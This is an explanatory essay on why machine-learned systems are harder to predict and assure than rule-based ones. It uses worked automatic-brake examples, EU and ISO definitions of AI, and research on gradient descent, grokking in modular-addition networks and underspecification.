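# Why machine-learned systems are harder to predict and to assure than rule-based ones

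## Written rules and learned models

Computer programs that make decisions come in two broad kinds. In a rule-based system, people write down the conditions for each decision. In machine learning, people collect examples of the decisions they want and run a procedure that adjusts numbers until the program's output fits the examples. Both kinds are decades old. Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, a trainable pattern recogniser, in 1957, and expert systems, which store specialists' knowledge as rules, were in use in factories by 1980. Engineers now put learned programs into cars, aircraft and medical devices, where a wrong output can injure someone. People often complain that these programs are unpredictable, and whether they are right depends on what they mean by the word.

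### One brake, built twice

An automatic car brake might receive two numbers, the distance to the obstacle ahead and the car's speed, and output whether to brake. An engineer writes one rule: brake if distance divided by speed is under 2 seconds. At 20 m/s, the car brakes if the obstacle is 30 m away, because the quotient is 1.5 s. If the obstacle is 60 m away, the quotient is 3 s and the car drives on.

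Reading this rule is enough to find out where it fails. A car that slows at a constant rate *a* needs *v*²/2*a* metres to stop from speed *v*. The rule applies the brakes at 2*v* metres, so the car stops in time only if *v* is at most 4*a*. On a dry road, with *a* at 8 m/s², that limit is 32 m/s, or about 115 km/h. At 36 m/s, the brakes come on at 72 m, but the car needs 81 m to stop. The engineer can repair the rule by raising the 2 to 2.5, and can state the whole effect beforehand. The car will also brake when the distance divided by the speed is between 2 and 2.5 seconds, and nothing else will change.

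For the learned version, the engineer records thousands of moments of human driving instead of writing a threshold. Each record contains a distance, a speed and whether the driver braked. She then chooses a formula under which the car brakes if *w*₁ × distance + *w*₂ × speed + *b* is above zero. A training procedure sets *w*₁, *w*₂ and *b* so that the formula matches the drivers' decisions as closely as possible. Suppose it sets *w*₁ to −0.11, *w*₂ to 0.19 and *b* to 0.6. At a distance of 30 m and a speed of 20 m/s, the sum is −3.3 + 3.8 + 0.6 = 1.1, so the car brakes.

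At 20 m/s the learned brake comes on at 40 m, exactly where the written rule applies it. The two differ at other speeds. At 36 m/s the learned brake comes on at about 68 m, later than under the written rule, which already braked too late. When the car is standing still, the learned brake is on whenever something is within 5.5 m. Nobody chose either behaviour. The late braking might come from a shortage of records at motorway speed, and the standstill braking from the straight-line form that the engineer picked for convenience.

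With three numbers she can still work all this out on paper, so a learned program can be readable. Large size and raw input both make it harder to read. If a camera image replaces the two measurements and a deep neural network (many layers of simple computing units, each passing numbers to the next) replaces the formula, the program has millions or billions of adjustable numbers. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) holds that engineers cannot inspect the inside of such a network to find its gaps and errors.

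Learned behaviour is also harder to trace. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at two helicopter makers and an avionics firm, explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that aviation standards assume engineers can trace each piece of behaviour from a written requirement ("the system shall ...") to the code and back. Engineers cannot do this with the numbers in a network. Coverage, an old measure of test quality, fails too. Testers of written software check that their tests have run every part of the code, and the two-second rule needs only two tests, one on each side of the threshold. In a neural network every input exercises every unit to some degree, so a single test case reaches 100 per cent coverage and the figure is useless for judging the tests.

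Engineers change a neural network's behaviour indirectly, by retraining it. If a self-driving car fails to brake for cyclists at dusk, the network has no written threshold for them to adjust. Instead, they add examples of cyclists at dusk to the data and train the network again. Any of its weights may change in the process, so behaviour they did not intend to alter may change too.

Designers can also combine written rules with learned models. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) analyzes an aircraft emergency braking system adapted from earlier literature. A network detects No Entry signs in camera images, and ordinary written logic counts the detections across 12 images before it confirms a sign. Engineers can calculate much of the design with arithmetic. At 30 knots, with 3 s for the pilot to react and a deceleration of 6 m/s², the aircraft needs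 about 66 m to stop, and the system has to detect signs from up to 85 m away. But no one can derive how often the network misses a sign in a single image this way.

### The vocabulary of training, use and assurance

A *model* is the learned formula with its numbers filled in, a function from inputs to outputs. The numbers are its *parameters*, or weights. *Training* sets the parameters, and *inference* runs the finished model on an input. Training usually involves some randomness, such as in the starting parameters and the order of the examples, and the *seed* is the number that fixes these choices.

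*Generalisation* is how the model behaves on inputs that were not in its training data. An *internal representation* is the pattern of numbers inside a network that stands for an input, or for some property of it such as a wet road. *Underspecification* means that many different models can fit the same data and pass the same test equally well. For example, the two brakes give the same result in a test at 20 m/s but different results at 36 m/s.

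A system's *operational design domain* is the stated set of conditions for its use, such as dry motorways in daylight. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the training data and the data the model receives in use. A *frozen model* keeps its parameters fixed in use, while a *continually learning system* keeps changing its parameters or its stored memory.

In safety engineering, a *specification* is a precise statement of what a system must and must not do. *Verification* checks that the system meets its specification, and *validation* checks that the specification suits the purpose. If the specification is "brake under 2 seconds", the written brake passes verification at 36 m/s but fails validation. (Machine-learning engineers use "validation data" in a different sense, for examples they set aside to tune the training process.) *Safety assurance* is the work of using evidence to build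 justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe. The word "acceptably" is needed because, as the National Academies put it, no system is free of risk, and engineers aim to reduce the risk below a level that society tolerates. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A *runtime monitor* is a separate check on a system in use that can switch to a safe fallback. For example, the two-second rule, using radar data, could monitor a camera network.

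### Data in place of a specification

People use machine learning mostly where they cannot write the rule. A two-second gap is easy to specify, but it is hard to express "there is a pedestrian in this image" as a condition on the brightness of a million pixels. The National Academies report that it remains unclear how anyone would specify such a property for a large vision model. Engineers therefore supply examples, and whatever those examples show serves as the specification of correct behaviour.

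A specification made of examples is always incomplete. A grey-scale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 possible shades per pixel, can take about 10 to the power of 24,000 different forms, and any collection of driving footage covers a negligible fraction of them. Between the recorded cases, safety depends on an assumption of smoothness, which is that an input between two training examples should get a response between theirs. This assumption is reasonable for distance and speed. If drivers braked at 25 m and at 35 m, the car should brake at 30 m. The assumption is less reliable for images, because every image is far from every other when compared pixel by pixel, and it is hard to say what "between" means.

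The data may also specify things that no one intended. If the recorded drivers were tired and braked late, late braking counts as correct in training. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that used snow in the background as evidence of a bear. The data had made snow part of the specification, but there was no written rule about snow for a reviewer to remove.

Written specifications also have gaps. The two-second rule, for example, doesn't mention ice. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, argue that much of what safety engineers blame on AI comes from the open road itself, where no developer can foresee every situation, however the software works inside. They are right that no specification covers everything, but a written rule still gives a definite answer in a situation nobody foresaw. An engineer can work out without a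 road test that the rule will brake at two seconds on ice, and that this is too late. To find out what the camera network will do on its first icy road, the same engineer has to test it there.

### What counts as AI in law and in standards

Legislators and standards bodies have tried to distinguish the two kinds of program, with mixed success. The European Union's AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 3* text, covers machine-based systems that operate with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the same wording after the amendments of July 2026. The key term is "infer", which in the Act covers building a system as well as running it. The European Commission's *Recital 12*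 text, the Act's commentary on the definition, excludes systems that follow "rules defined solely by natural persons". It also includes "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" that draw inferences from knowledge people have encoded, so an expert system seems to fit both descriptions.

ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI safety in road vehicles, defines an AI model more narrowly, as a construct that generates an inference or prediction "without being completely defined by human knowledge". Nolte and colleagues, who quote this definition, prefer it to the Act's wording, which they call "extremely broad and partially blurry". They argue that any sufficiently complex set of rules could be said to infer something.

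The Commission tried to settle the doubtful cases in a non-binding document, the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). Applied to the brake and its relatives, the two approaches come out like this:

| Program | AI Act, following the European Commission | ISO/PAS 8800, following Nolte and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Two-second rule | Not AI: fixed rules that people programmed | Not AI: predefined rules only |
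| Expert system | AI in one paragraph (early medical diagnosis), "non-AI" in another (certain medical device systems) | AI, if it performs logical inference on a knowledge base |
| Brake with three learned parameters | Probably not AI: in form a logistic regression, an old statistical method | AI: the data set the numbers |
| Readable rules that a program extracts from data | AI: rule learning is among the listed techniques | AI: the data set the rules |
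| Camera network | AI | AI |

The third row is odd because the Commission excludes logistic regression from the definition, yet the three-parameter brake got its behaviour from data, including its late braking at 36 m/s. The Commission's reason is that logistic regression does not go beyond "basic data processing", and it takes long-established use as a sign of that. The treatment of expert systems is no clearer. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a legal blog's comment on the draft, objected that the contradictions of recital 12 had been "replicated and magnified". ISO's phrase is also open to dispute. Experts supplied every rule in an expert system, so one could say that human knowledge defines the system completely and that only its conclusions are new.

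For safety, it is more useful to classify a system by where its behaviour came from. A system is rule-based if people wrote its conditions, as in expert systems, and learned if a procedure fitted them to data, even if the result looks like a rule. Suppose a program extracts "brake if distance divided by speed is under 1.9 seconds" from driving records. An engineer can read and check this as easily as a rule written by a person, but the only basis for the 1.9-second threshold is what the recorded drivers happened to do.

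### Written rules that surprise their authors

People who write rules do not always understand everything their rules will do. For example, the braking program might have a second rule not to brake if the car behind is less than one second away. Each rule is sensible, but they contradict each other when an obstacle is 1.5 seconds ahead and a lorry is 0.8 seconds behind. Perhaps neither rule's author considered this case, in which the order of the lines in the program determines whether the car brakes.

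Large expert systems had this problem. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reported that XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure customers' computers, had grown to 6,200 rules after seven years, and that about half of them changed every year. A set of 6,200 rules contains about 19 million pairs that might interact, as well as longer chains in which the conclusion of one rule sets off the next. Soloway and colleagues found XCON's performance satisfactory but noted that the system was becoming ever harder to change, and the company designed a new rule language for its successor. Their paper was about maintenance and did not count how often the system behaved unexpectedly, but changing it would not have grown so hard if the maintainers could have foreseen how each new rule would interact with the rest.

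XCON's maintainers did keep one advantage over the owners of a camera network. When a rule-based system produces a strange result, someone can list the rules that fired, in order, and find the one to blame. The surprise has an explanation in sentences that a person wrote. (Repairing it is another matter, since a rule that contributed to one wrong answer may be holding up a hundred right ones.)

### Three meanings of "unpredictable"

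XCON was unpredictable in one sense but perfectly regular in another. Arguments about machine learning get confused because people use "unpredictable" for at least three different properties.

A system is *unrepeatable* if the same input gives different outputs on different occasions. It is *unforeseeable* if nobody can tell what it will output for a given input without running it. It is *unbounded* if nobody can state reliable limits on what it will do with inputs no one has tried.

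A frozen model can be repeatable. Pai treats it as a fixed mathematical function, which returns the same output whenever it gets the same input. If it gets an image wrong once, it will get that image wrong every time. Designers can add randomness on purpose, as they do in chatbots that choose each word partly at random, and a system that keeps learning may answer the same input differently after an update, but machine learning requires neither.

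This raises a puzzle, since engineers speak of a model's probability of failure, and a fixed function has nothing random in it. Pai's definition shows where the chance comes in:

P(failure) = Σ 1(*x*) · P(*x*)

The sum runs over all possible inputs *x*. The term 1(*x*) equals 1 if the model's output for *x* is wrong and 0 if it is right, and P(*x*) is how often *x* occurs. Only P(*x*) is a matter of chance, and it depends on the world outside the model. If a camera-based brake fails only on images of thick fog, and one image in 10,000 shows thick fog, the brake fails once in 10,000 images. On a coast where one image in 100 shows thick fog, it fails a hundred times as often, with every parameter unchanged.

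The same repeatable model can be impossible to predict without running it, because nobody can do millions of multiplications in their head. This is also true of many ordinary programs, including XCON, but it hardly matters when the input is available, because one can run the program and see. It matters for inputs that nobody has yet. An engineer knows what the two-second rule will output for every distance and speed, including combinations no car has yet met. For a large network, she knows only the outputs on the cases she has tried and whatever she can infer from them. Perfect results on the training data guarantee nothing about new images, and the available statistical guarantees rest on assumptions that, according to the National Academies, do not hold in practice. Pai notes that one cannot calculate the error on unseen inputs exactly and can at best bound it with some probability. Such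 a bound also applies to the average over many inputs, so it does not show what will happen on any particular one.

Bezzecchi and colleagues, however, write that the outputs of learned systems are "neither random nor unpredictable", because they are statistically consistent with the training data, and that similar inputs get consistent responses. They are right that the outputs are not random, since a frozen model gives the same output whenever it gets the same input. If the inputs in use resemble the training data, engineers can also forecast how often the model will be wrong, without knowing which inputs it will get wrong.

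This does not make the model's behaviour predictable in each case, and it does not set limits on that behaviour. The clause about similar inputs is the weak part of Bezzecchi and colleagues' sentence. The National Academies reproduce two photographs of a school bus that look identical to people, although one has had a tiny, carefully chosen change made to its pixels. AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, classifies the original as a school bus and the altered one as an ostrich. Bezzecchi and colleagues themselves list the difficulty of detecting unintended behaviour in edge cases and of showing acceptable performance on data unlike the training data. Their sentence is best read as a valid correction to the word "random".

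### The machine that sorts data by itself

People outside engineering often give a partly correct explanation of why machine-learned systems are unpredictable. They say the machine takes in a lot of data, organises it by itself and makes its own connections, so nobody knows what will come out. This explanation leaves out most of the people involved in building the system.

People choose the data a model learns from. For the brake, they decided whose driving to record, on which roads and in what weather, and what counted as braking. They also choose the objective, which is the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. If a missed braking counts ten times as much as a needless one, the car will tend to brake earlier, though no one has written a rule about distance. They choose the architecture, meaning the form of the function, which could be a straight-line formula with three numbers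 or a network with fifty layers. Finally, they decide when to stop training and which of the resulting models to install. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the US aviation regulator warns against personifying AI because accountability has to rest with the designers and developers.

The picture fits *unsupervised learning* best, where the data have no labels and the procedure looks for groups or regularities. The European Commission gives the example of drug companies that group chemical compounds by similarity. No one states in advance what the groups should be, although someone still has to choose what "similar" means. The brake is a case of *supervised learning*, because every record is labelled with the answer and the model does not determine what the two categories are.

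People do not choose the value of any single parameter. In a deep network, they do not choose the internal representations either. Training determines which features of an image the network uses, such as the outline of a cyclist or the grey of the road behind him. It also determines which of the many functions consistent with the records the model ends up with. To that extent, no one chooses the connections, which form as training adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. In a frozen model, this process ends before the first customer starts the car.

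## How training sorts data and forms connections

Training is a short calculation that a computer repeats thousands or millions of times. The program runs some examples through the model, measures how wrong the outputs are, and works out for every parameter whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error. It then moves each parameter a little in the better direction. This process, or a similar one, produces the groups and connections that people mention when they describe machine learning.

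### One step of gradient descent

The usual method is gradient descent, and one step of it is

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters and L for the *loss*, the number that measures the error. The gradient ∇L has one entry per parameter, equal to how steeply the loss rises as that parameter increases. The minus sign moves each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. The *learning rate* η, which an engineer picks, scales the size of the move.

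Logistic regression, the method behind the three-parameter brake, is small enough to work by hand. With a single input *x*, the model computes *wx* + *b* and squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*wx* + *b*))

The loss is −ln *p* when the correct label is 1 and −ln(1 − *p*) when it is 0, so a confident wrong output produces a large loss. Differentiating the loss gives a gradient whose entries are (*p* − *y*)*x* for the weight *w* and *p* − *y* for the bias *b*, where *y* is the correct label.

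Let *w* and *b* start at 0, and let the first record have input 1 and label 1, meaning the driver braked. The model's probability of braking is 0.5, and both entries of the gradient are −0.5. With a learning rate of 1, *w* and *b* each increase to 0.5. For the same input, *wx* + *b* is now 1, the probability is 0.73, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.31. Another step on the same record would raise the probability to 0.82.

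The first step also changed the output for inputs that no record covered. The probability rose from 0.5 to 0.82 at *x* = 2 and fell from 0.5 to 0.27 at *x* = −3. Those changes follow from one driver's decision at *x* = 1 and the form of the equation. All generalisation, useful or harmful, works this way. A parameter affects the output for many inputs, so a correction for one input also changes the output for the others.

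Records can also conflict. If nine out of ten drivers braked at *x* = 1, the loss on those ten records is lowest when the model outputs 0.9, and gradient descent moves the parameters towards values that give 0.9.

Training a deep network requires the same gradient for millions of parameters. The program computes it by *backpropagation*, which applies the chain rule of calculus from the output back through the layers. The program usually processes a small batch of examples at a time, and a full pass through the training set is an *epoch*. A deep network's loss has many valleys, and the starting point helps determine which one training ends in, whereas the loss of a logistic regression has a single valley that training reaches from any starting point if the steps are small enough.

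### Sorting without labels

K-means clustering shows the same dependence on the starting point, even with only four data points. It sorts unlabelled points into *k* groups, a number that a person chooses. The program places *k* centres among the points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. Neither step can increase the total squared distance between the points and their centres, so the procedure always stops.

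The four corners of a rectangle 3 wide and 2 high can be sorted into two groups, each with a centre. If the centres start on the two bottom corners, each top corner is nearest to the centre directly below it, so the groups are left and right. The centres then move to the midpoints of the short sides. Every corner is now 1 away from its centre, and the total squared distance is 4.

If the centres start on the two left-hand corners instead, each right-hand corner is 3 away from the centre at its own height and 3.6 away from the other. The groups are now bottom and top, the centres move to the midpoints of the long sides, and the total is 4 × 1.5², which is 9. This grouping is worse by the program's own measure, but it is stable because each corner is 1.5 from its own centre and 2.5 from the other.

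A program that starts from two corners picked at random has six possible pairs. The two vertical pairs lead to bottom and top groups, and the other four lead to left and right groups, so the program ends in the worse grouping one time in three. If the rectangle is 30 wide, the odds stay the same, but the total is 900 for the worse grouping and 4 for the better one.

Practitioners deal with this by running k-means from many starts and keeping the grouping with the lowest total. That grouping is still best only by the measure they chose, which depends on the units. If someone records the width in metres and the height in centimetres, the rectangle becomes 3 by 200. Grouping the points into left and right now gives a total of 40,000, while bottom and top still gives 9, so the change of unit has switched the best grouping.

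### Layers that re-describe the data

K-means groups data using the measurements it is given, without changing them. A neural network also changes how the data is represented, which is most of what its layers do.

A lane warning might need to sound when a car is more than 0.5 m from the middle of its lane, on either side. It should sound at −0.8 m and 0.8 m, and stay silent at 0. No formula of the form *wx* + *b* > 0, where *x* is the car's position, works here, because a straight line that is above zero at −0.8 and 0.8 is also above zero at 0, halfway between them.

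A layer of two simple units solves the problem. One unit outputs *x* if *x* is positive and 0 otherwise, and the other outputs −*x* if *x* is negative and 0 otherwise. The three positions become the pairs (0, 0.8), (0, 0) and (0.8, 0). Now the rule "the two numbers add up to more than 0.5" gives the right answer in every case. The layer has moved the points so that a straight line can separate them, without adding any information about the car.

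A deep network does this layer after layer, and gradient descent uses the errors at the output to set the weights in every layer. In a network for photographs, the early layers typically respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to larger shapes such as wheels. Before deep learning, engineers had to design such features by hand, according to the National Academies. Deep learning cut the error rate on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, from 26 per cent to less than 3 per cent.

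### Predicting the next token

Language models learn associations from unlabelled text. The model predicts each *token* (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it, and the text supplies the correct answer. The model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the loss is −ln of the probability it gave to the token that came next. If the text reads "the driver slammed on the brakes" and the model gave "brakes" a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.6. At 0.5, it would be 0.69.

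The gradient step raises the output for "brakes" after those words and lowers it for all other words. The same parameters also affect the predictions for millions of other sentences, so later steps reverse a change that helps with one sentence but hurts the others. Changes that help with many sentences about cars accumulate, so the model acquires connections between "driver", "brakes" and "skid" without anyone listing them.

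Some of what models learn in training is much stranger than word association. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested three language models with 6 to 8 billion parameters on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got between 77 and 98 per cent of the sums right. The researchers found that the models represent each number as something close to a point on a helix. One part of the representation grows steadily with the number, while other parts move in circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The circle with period 10 gives the last digit, and the one with period 2 distinguishes odd from even. On their account, the models add two numbers by combining their positions on these circles, much as one adds hours on a clock face.

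To test whether GPT-J, one of the models, relies on the helix, the researchers ran it on a sum with one number changed, then put the helix for the original number back into its internal state. This raised the original answer's score by about 7.2 points, compared with 8.3 when they put back the whole state, which is good evidence that GPT-J uses the helix for addition. The fit was poorer for integer division, multiplying by 1.5 and a simple equation, so the helix is probably not the only way these models represent numbers. Nikankin and colleagues had earlier argued that language models do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics in particular neurons rather than a single procedure. Under either account, the training text contained sums written in ordinary digits, and no one specified that the models should represent numbers as circles.

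### Data that a system makes for itself

Logistic regression, k-means and next-token prediction on stored text use data that exist before training starts, while reinforcement learning generates data during training. The model acts in the world or in a simulator, the result receives a reward score, and training makes well-rewarded actions more likely.

The small brake model can learn this way too. With *w* and *b* at 0, it brakes with probability 0.5. Suppose it brakes at *x* = 1 and the simulator returns a reward of 1. A common update rule raises the logarithm of the action's probability in proportion to the reward, which here produces the same step as before, from 0.5 to 0.73. Unlike before, the step also changes the data. In the next 100 such moments the car will brake about 73 times instead of 50, so the program collects more experience of braking and less of driving on. If the reward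 does not penalize needless braking, the car may soon brake nearly every time, and the simulator will hardly ever show what happens when it drives on.

AlphaGo, the National Academies' example of reinforcement learning, beat the world champion at Go. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned the game entirely by playing against itself. People set the rules and defined a win, and everything else in the training data came from the system's own moves. No person selected the positions it trained on, and many had probably never come up in a human game.

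Self-play and synthetic data both expand the training data without a person choosing the examples. With synthetic data, one model writes texts or problems, and developers train the same model or a different one on the output. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists this among the responses to a shortage of high-quality human text. Developers also train models on agent trajectories, which are step-by-step records of what a model did while working on a task, such as repairing a faulty program. An automatic test marks the attempts that succeeded, and developers train on the records of those attempts.

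People wrote the text in a web collection, and developers chose the sources and filters, even though nobody has read all of it. The popular picture of a machine that gathers ever more data by itself fits some systems but few ordinary classifiers.

Even when the training data expand, they stay within limits that people set. The National Academies describe drones that learned to race by reinforcement learning. People chose the course, though not the individual flights in the training data. One drone beat the Swiss champion by half a second, but after a small change to the track, human champions easily beat the drones.

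### The modular addition network

In a few small cases, researchers have recovered the whole procedure a network learned in training. The best-known case began in 2022, when Power and colleagues reported that small networks could fit their training examples perfectly, fail on new examples for a long time, and then rather suddenly get them right. They called this puzzling behavior *grokking*.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) examined the inner workings of such a network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. The network was trained to add two numbers from 0 to 112, divide the sum by 113 and give the remainder. For 100 and 50, the sum is 150 and the answer is 37. The researchers trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, or about 3,830. It was a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, but with only one layer. It had more than 200,000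 parameters, which is ample for storing 3,830 answers one by one.

A programmer would solve this with one line of code. The network solves it with trigonometry. It places each number on a circle, at an angle of *k*/113 of a full turn for each unit, where *k* is a fixed whole number. With *k* = 14, the number 100 sits 0.389 of the way round, after whole turns are dropped, and 50 sits 0.195 of the way round. Adding the angles gives 0.584, which is where 37 sits. The network does the addition with a school identity, in which *w* is the angle per unit:

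cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*

It then gives every candidate answer *c* a score of cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*), which is highest when *c* is correct.

A single circle barely separates the correct answer from some wrong ones. On the circle with *k* = 14, the correct answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores from five circles, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer gets 5 and the one off by 8 gets about 1.4.

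Nanda and colleagues had several pieces of evidence that the network computes its answers this way. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in its output scores. The loss rose sharply when they deleted any one of the five frequencies, but fell by 70 per cent when they deleted all the others, which suggests that everything outside the five circles was leftover noise. Of the 512 units in the network's main computing layer, 433 followed a simple formula at a single frequency.

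The researchers could then look for the circles at each stage of training. Up to epoch 1,400, the network memorised its training pairs and made no use of the five frequencies. From 1,400 to 9,400, its results on new pairs stayed poor, but deleting the five frequencies increasingly worsened its results on the training pairs, so the trigonometric procedure was already taking over. Results on new pairs improved sharply only between 9,400 and 14,000, as the memorised answers faded.

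The researchers attribute the fading to *weight decay*, a common setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. Storing thousands of separate answers takes larger parameters than the circles do, so once the circles work, weight decay favours them over the stored answers. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the networks never suddenly improved on new pairs. With more training data, results on old and new pairs improved together, without a delay.

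So the jump was sudden only in the test score. This offers limited reassurance, because the researchers could define their measurements only after working out the finished procedure by hand, and they say they had no way to predict when a jump would come. Their network also had only one layer and learned a single task.

### Later findings on delayed generalisation

Later researchers have mostly kept this description and added an explanation of the causes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, credits Varma and colleagues with explaining grokking as a competition under weight decay between a memorising and a generalising mechanism. They correctly predicted that a network that has generalised can go back to memorising if training continues on too small a set of examples. The review also notes that delayed generalisation occurs outside arithmetic.

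The circles may start forming even earlier than the 2023 timeline suggests. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) examined networks that scored 0.4 per cent because much of their training data had wrong labels. The researchers used the weak wave patterns in the networks' weights to build cleaned-up versions, which scored 95.8 per cent. They conclude that the late jump in accuracy comes from sharpening a procedure the network already has.

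Some of the details depend on chance. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) show that several frequencies compete inside each unit of a two-layer network, and they prove for a simplified version that the random starting values determine which one dominates. The frequency that starts out strongest and best aligned grows fastest and crowds out the others. It is less clear why training produces circles at all. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that He and colleagues' analysis assumes that waves are the right way to describe the weights, and aims to derive the waves from the training data instead.

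The training method also affects how a network spreads a computation across its units. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 31. With a standard method, the computation used the equivalent of about 154 of a layer's 256 units. When they rescaled the gradient so that every unit received an equally strong correction, the figure rose to 254, and accuracy on new pairs fell from 99.8 to 97.6 per cent. The networks learned the same procedure in both cases. The spread-out version coped better when the researchers deleted units at random, and the concentrated version adapted to subtraction about twice as fast, but a test of addition would not have revealed either difference.

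It is harder to establish whether large language models go through anything similar. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) identifies two obstacles. The training text mixes many sources, and most of it is used only about once, so there is no long period of repetition after the model has fitted its data. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) found a way to look for the effect anyway, described in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*. They trained small models, with 35 to 130 million parameters, on web text and tested them on pairs of sentences where only one sentence is grammatical. They separated the pairs whose key phrase appeared word for word in the training text from the rest.

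For five grammatical patterns, the models reached 80 per cent accuracy sooner on phrases that occurred in the training text than on phrases that did not. A sixth pattern showed no such lag. In the five, the models seem to have moved from remembering phrases to using something more like a rule. Dividing the phrases at random into groups of the same sizes rarely produced such a lag. However, the phrases in the training text probably also contain more common words, which might explain part of the lag, and the researchers had selected patterns in which they could measure a transition.

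### Where intention drops out

The addition network learned to compute correct remainders using trigonometry, though the people who trained it had not specified a method. Any other method that gave the same outputs would have had the same loss, and some networks do use another. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two slightly different transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. One added angles, as Nanda and colleagues' network did. The other took the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle and computed the answer from the midpoint's direction.

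Unlike adding angles, the midpoint method is unreliable when two numbers sit almost opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is close to the centre and its direction is hard to read. The network compensates by using several circles, on which different pairs of numbers are opposite. It got 33 per cent of the answers right with only one circle left in place, and 91 per cent with three.

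*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that both methods are versions of a single, more general procedure, which combines several rough classifications of the answer to narrow it down. That may well be the better description of what the networks have in common. But the two methods still differ in which inputs are difficult for a single circle, and nothing in the training objective refers to that difference.

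The loss is calculated from the model's output *p* and the label *y*, with no term for how the model arrived at *p*. For example, a braking model might have two inputs, one that is 1 when the vehicle ahead is too close and one that is 1 when that vehicle's brake lights are on. If the two inputs agree in every training record, a weight of 2 on closeness and 0 on the lights gives the same outputs as 0 and 2, or as 1 and 1, so all three have the same loss. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent raises them equally and ends with an even split. Weight decay also favours the even split, since 1² + 1² is less than 2², but this penalty depends only on the size of the weights, not on which input is a better reason to brake.

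The engineer wanted the car to brake because the vehicle ahead was close, but none of the inputs, records, labels or loss she chose specified that reason. If she thinks to add records of close vehicles with their lights off, the weights will shift towards closeness. Those records still only give the program more outputs to match, and the objective scores those outputs regardless of how the parameters produce them.

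## Why training runs differ and abilities appear abruptly

The training objective scores only outputs, so many different models can score equally well, and the random seed often determines which one training produces.

### Two cues that always agree

In the earlier braking model, the two inputs, closeness and brake lights, agree in every training record. If each input is +1 for yes and −1 for no, and the car brakes when the weighted sum is above zero, then the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) all classify every record correctly.

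A close vehicle with its lights off gives the input (1, −1). With weights (1, 0), the sum is 1 and the car brakes. With weights (0, 1), the sum is −1 and the car drives on. With weights (0.5, 0.5), the sum is 0, which doesn't determine what the car does.

More testing of the usual kind doesn't help. Engineers normally set aside some records at random before training and test the model on those. The two inputs agree in these records too, so all three models score 100 per cent however many records are set aside.

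The starting weights determine which model training produces. Suppose training minimises the squared difference between the sum and the correct answer, +1 for braking and −1 for driving on. As before, each step moves both weights by the same amount, so the difference between the weights never changes, while the sum of the weights moves towards 1. Training that starts at (0.5, −0.5) therefore ends at (1, 0), and training that starts at (−0.5, 0.5) ends at (0, 1). If a random seed sets the starting weights, it also determines what the car does behind a vehicle with broken brake lights. Weight decay would pull every run towards equal weights, but a model with equal weights gives no decision in this case.

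### Retraining with only the seed changed

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, defined this condition formally and went looking for it in practical systems. A training procedure picks a model *f* from some class of functions and aims for a low expected loss

R(*f*) = E[ℓ(*f*(X), Y)]

where ℓ is the loss on one example and E is the average over examples (X, Y) from the training distribution. The procedure is underspecified if it could return many models with nearly the same R. This does harm when those models behave differently on other inputs, because the procedure has no basis for preferring the ones that behave well.

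D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a textbook two-parameter model of an epidemic. Infected people pass on the disease at a rate β and stay infectious for D days on average. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and this rate is all that can be estimated from early case counts. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 gives growth of 0.2 per day, and so does a β of 0.7 with a D of 2. Both fit the early counts, but about 30 per cent of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic and under 5 per cent at the peak of the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to simulated early data, the forecast depended on the starting value of D, and some forecasts of the peak were orders of magnitude apart.

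Nobody can solve for the set of equally good deep networks in this way, so the researchers sampled it. They retrained the same network on the same data with new seeds, confirmed that ordinary test scores barely moved, and then ran *stress tests*, which use inputs chosen to probe a property that matters in practice. A few dozen seeds reach only a small part of the set, so the method is more likely to understate the differences than exaggerate them.

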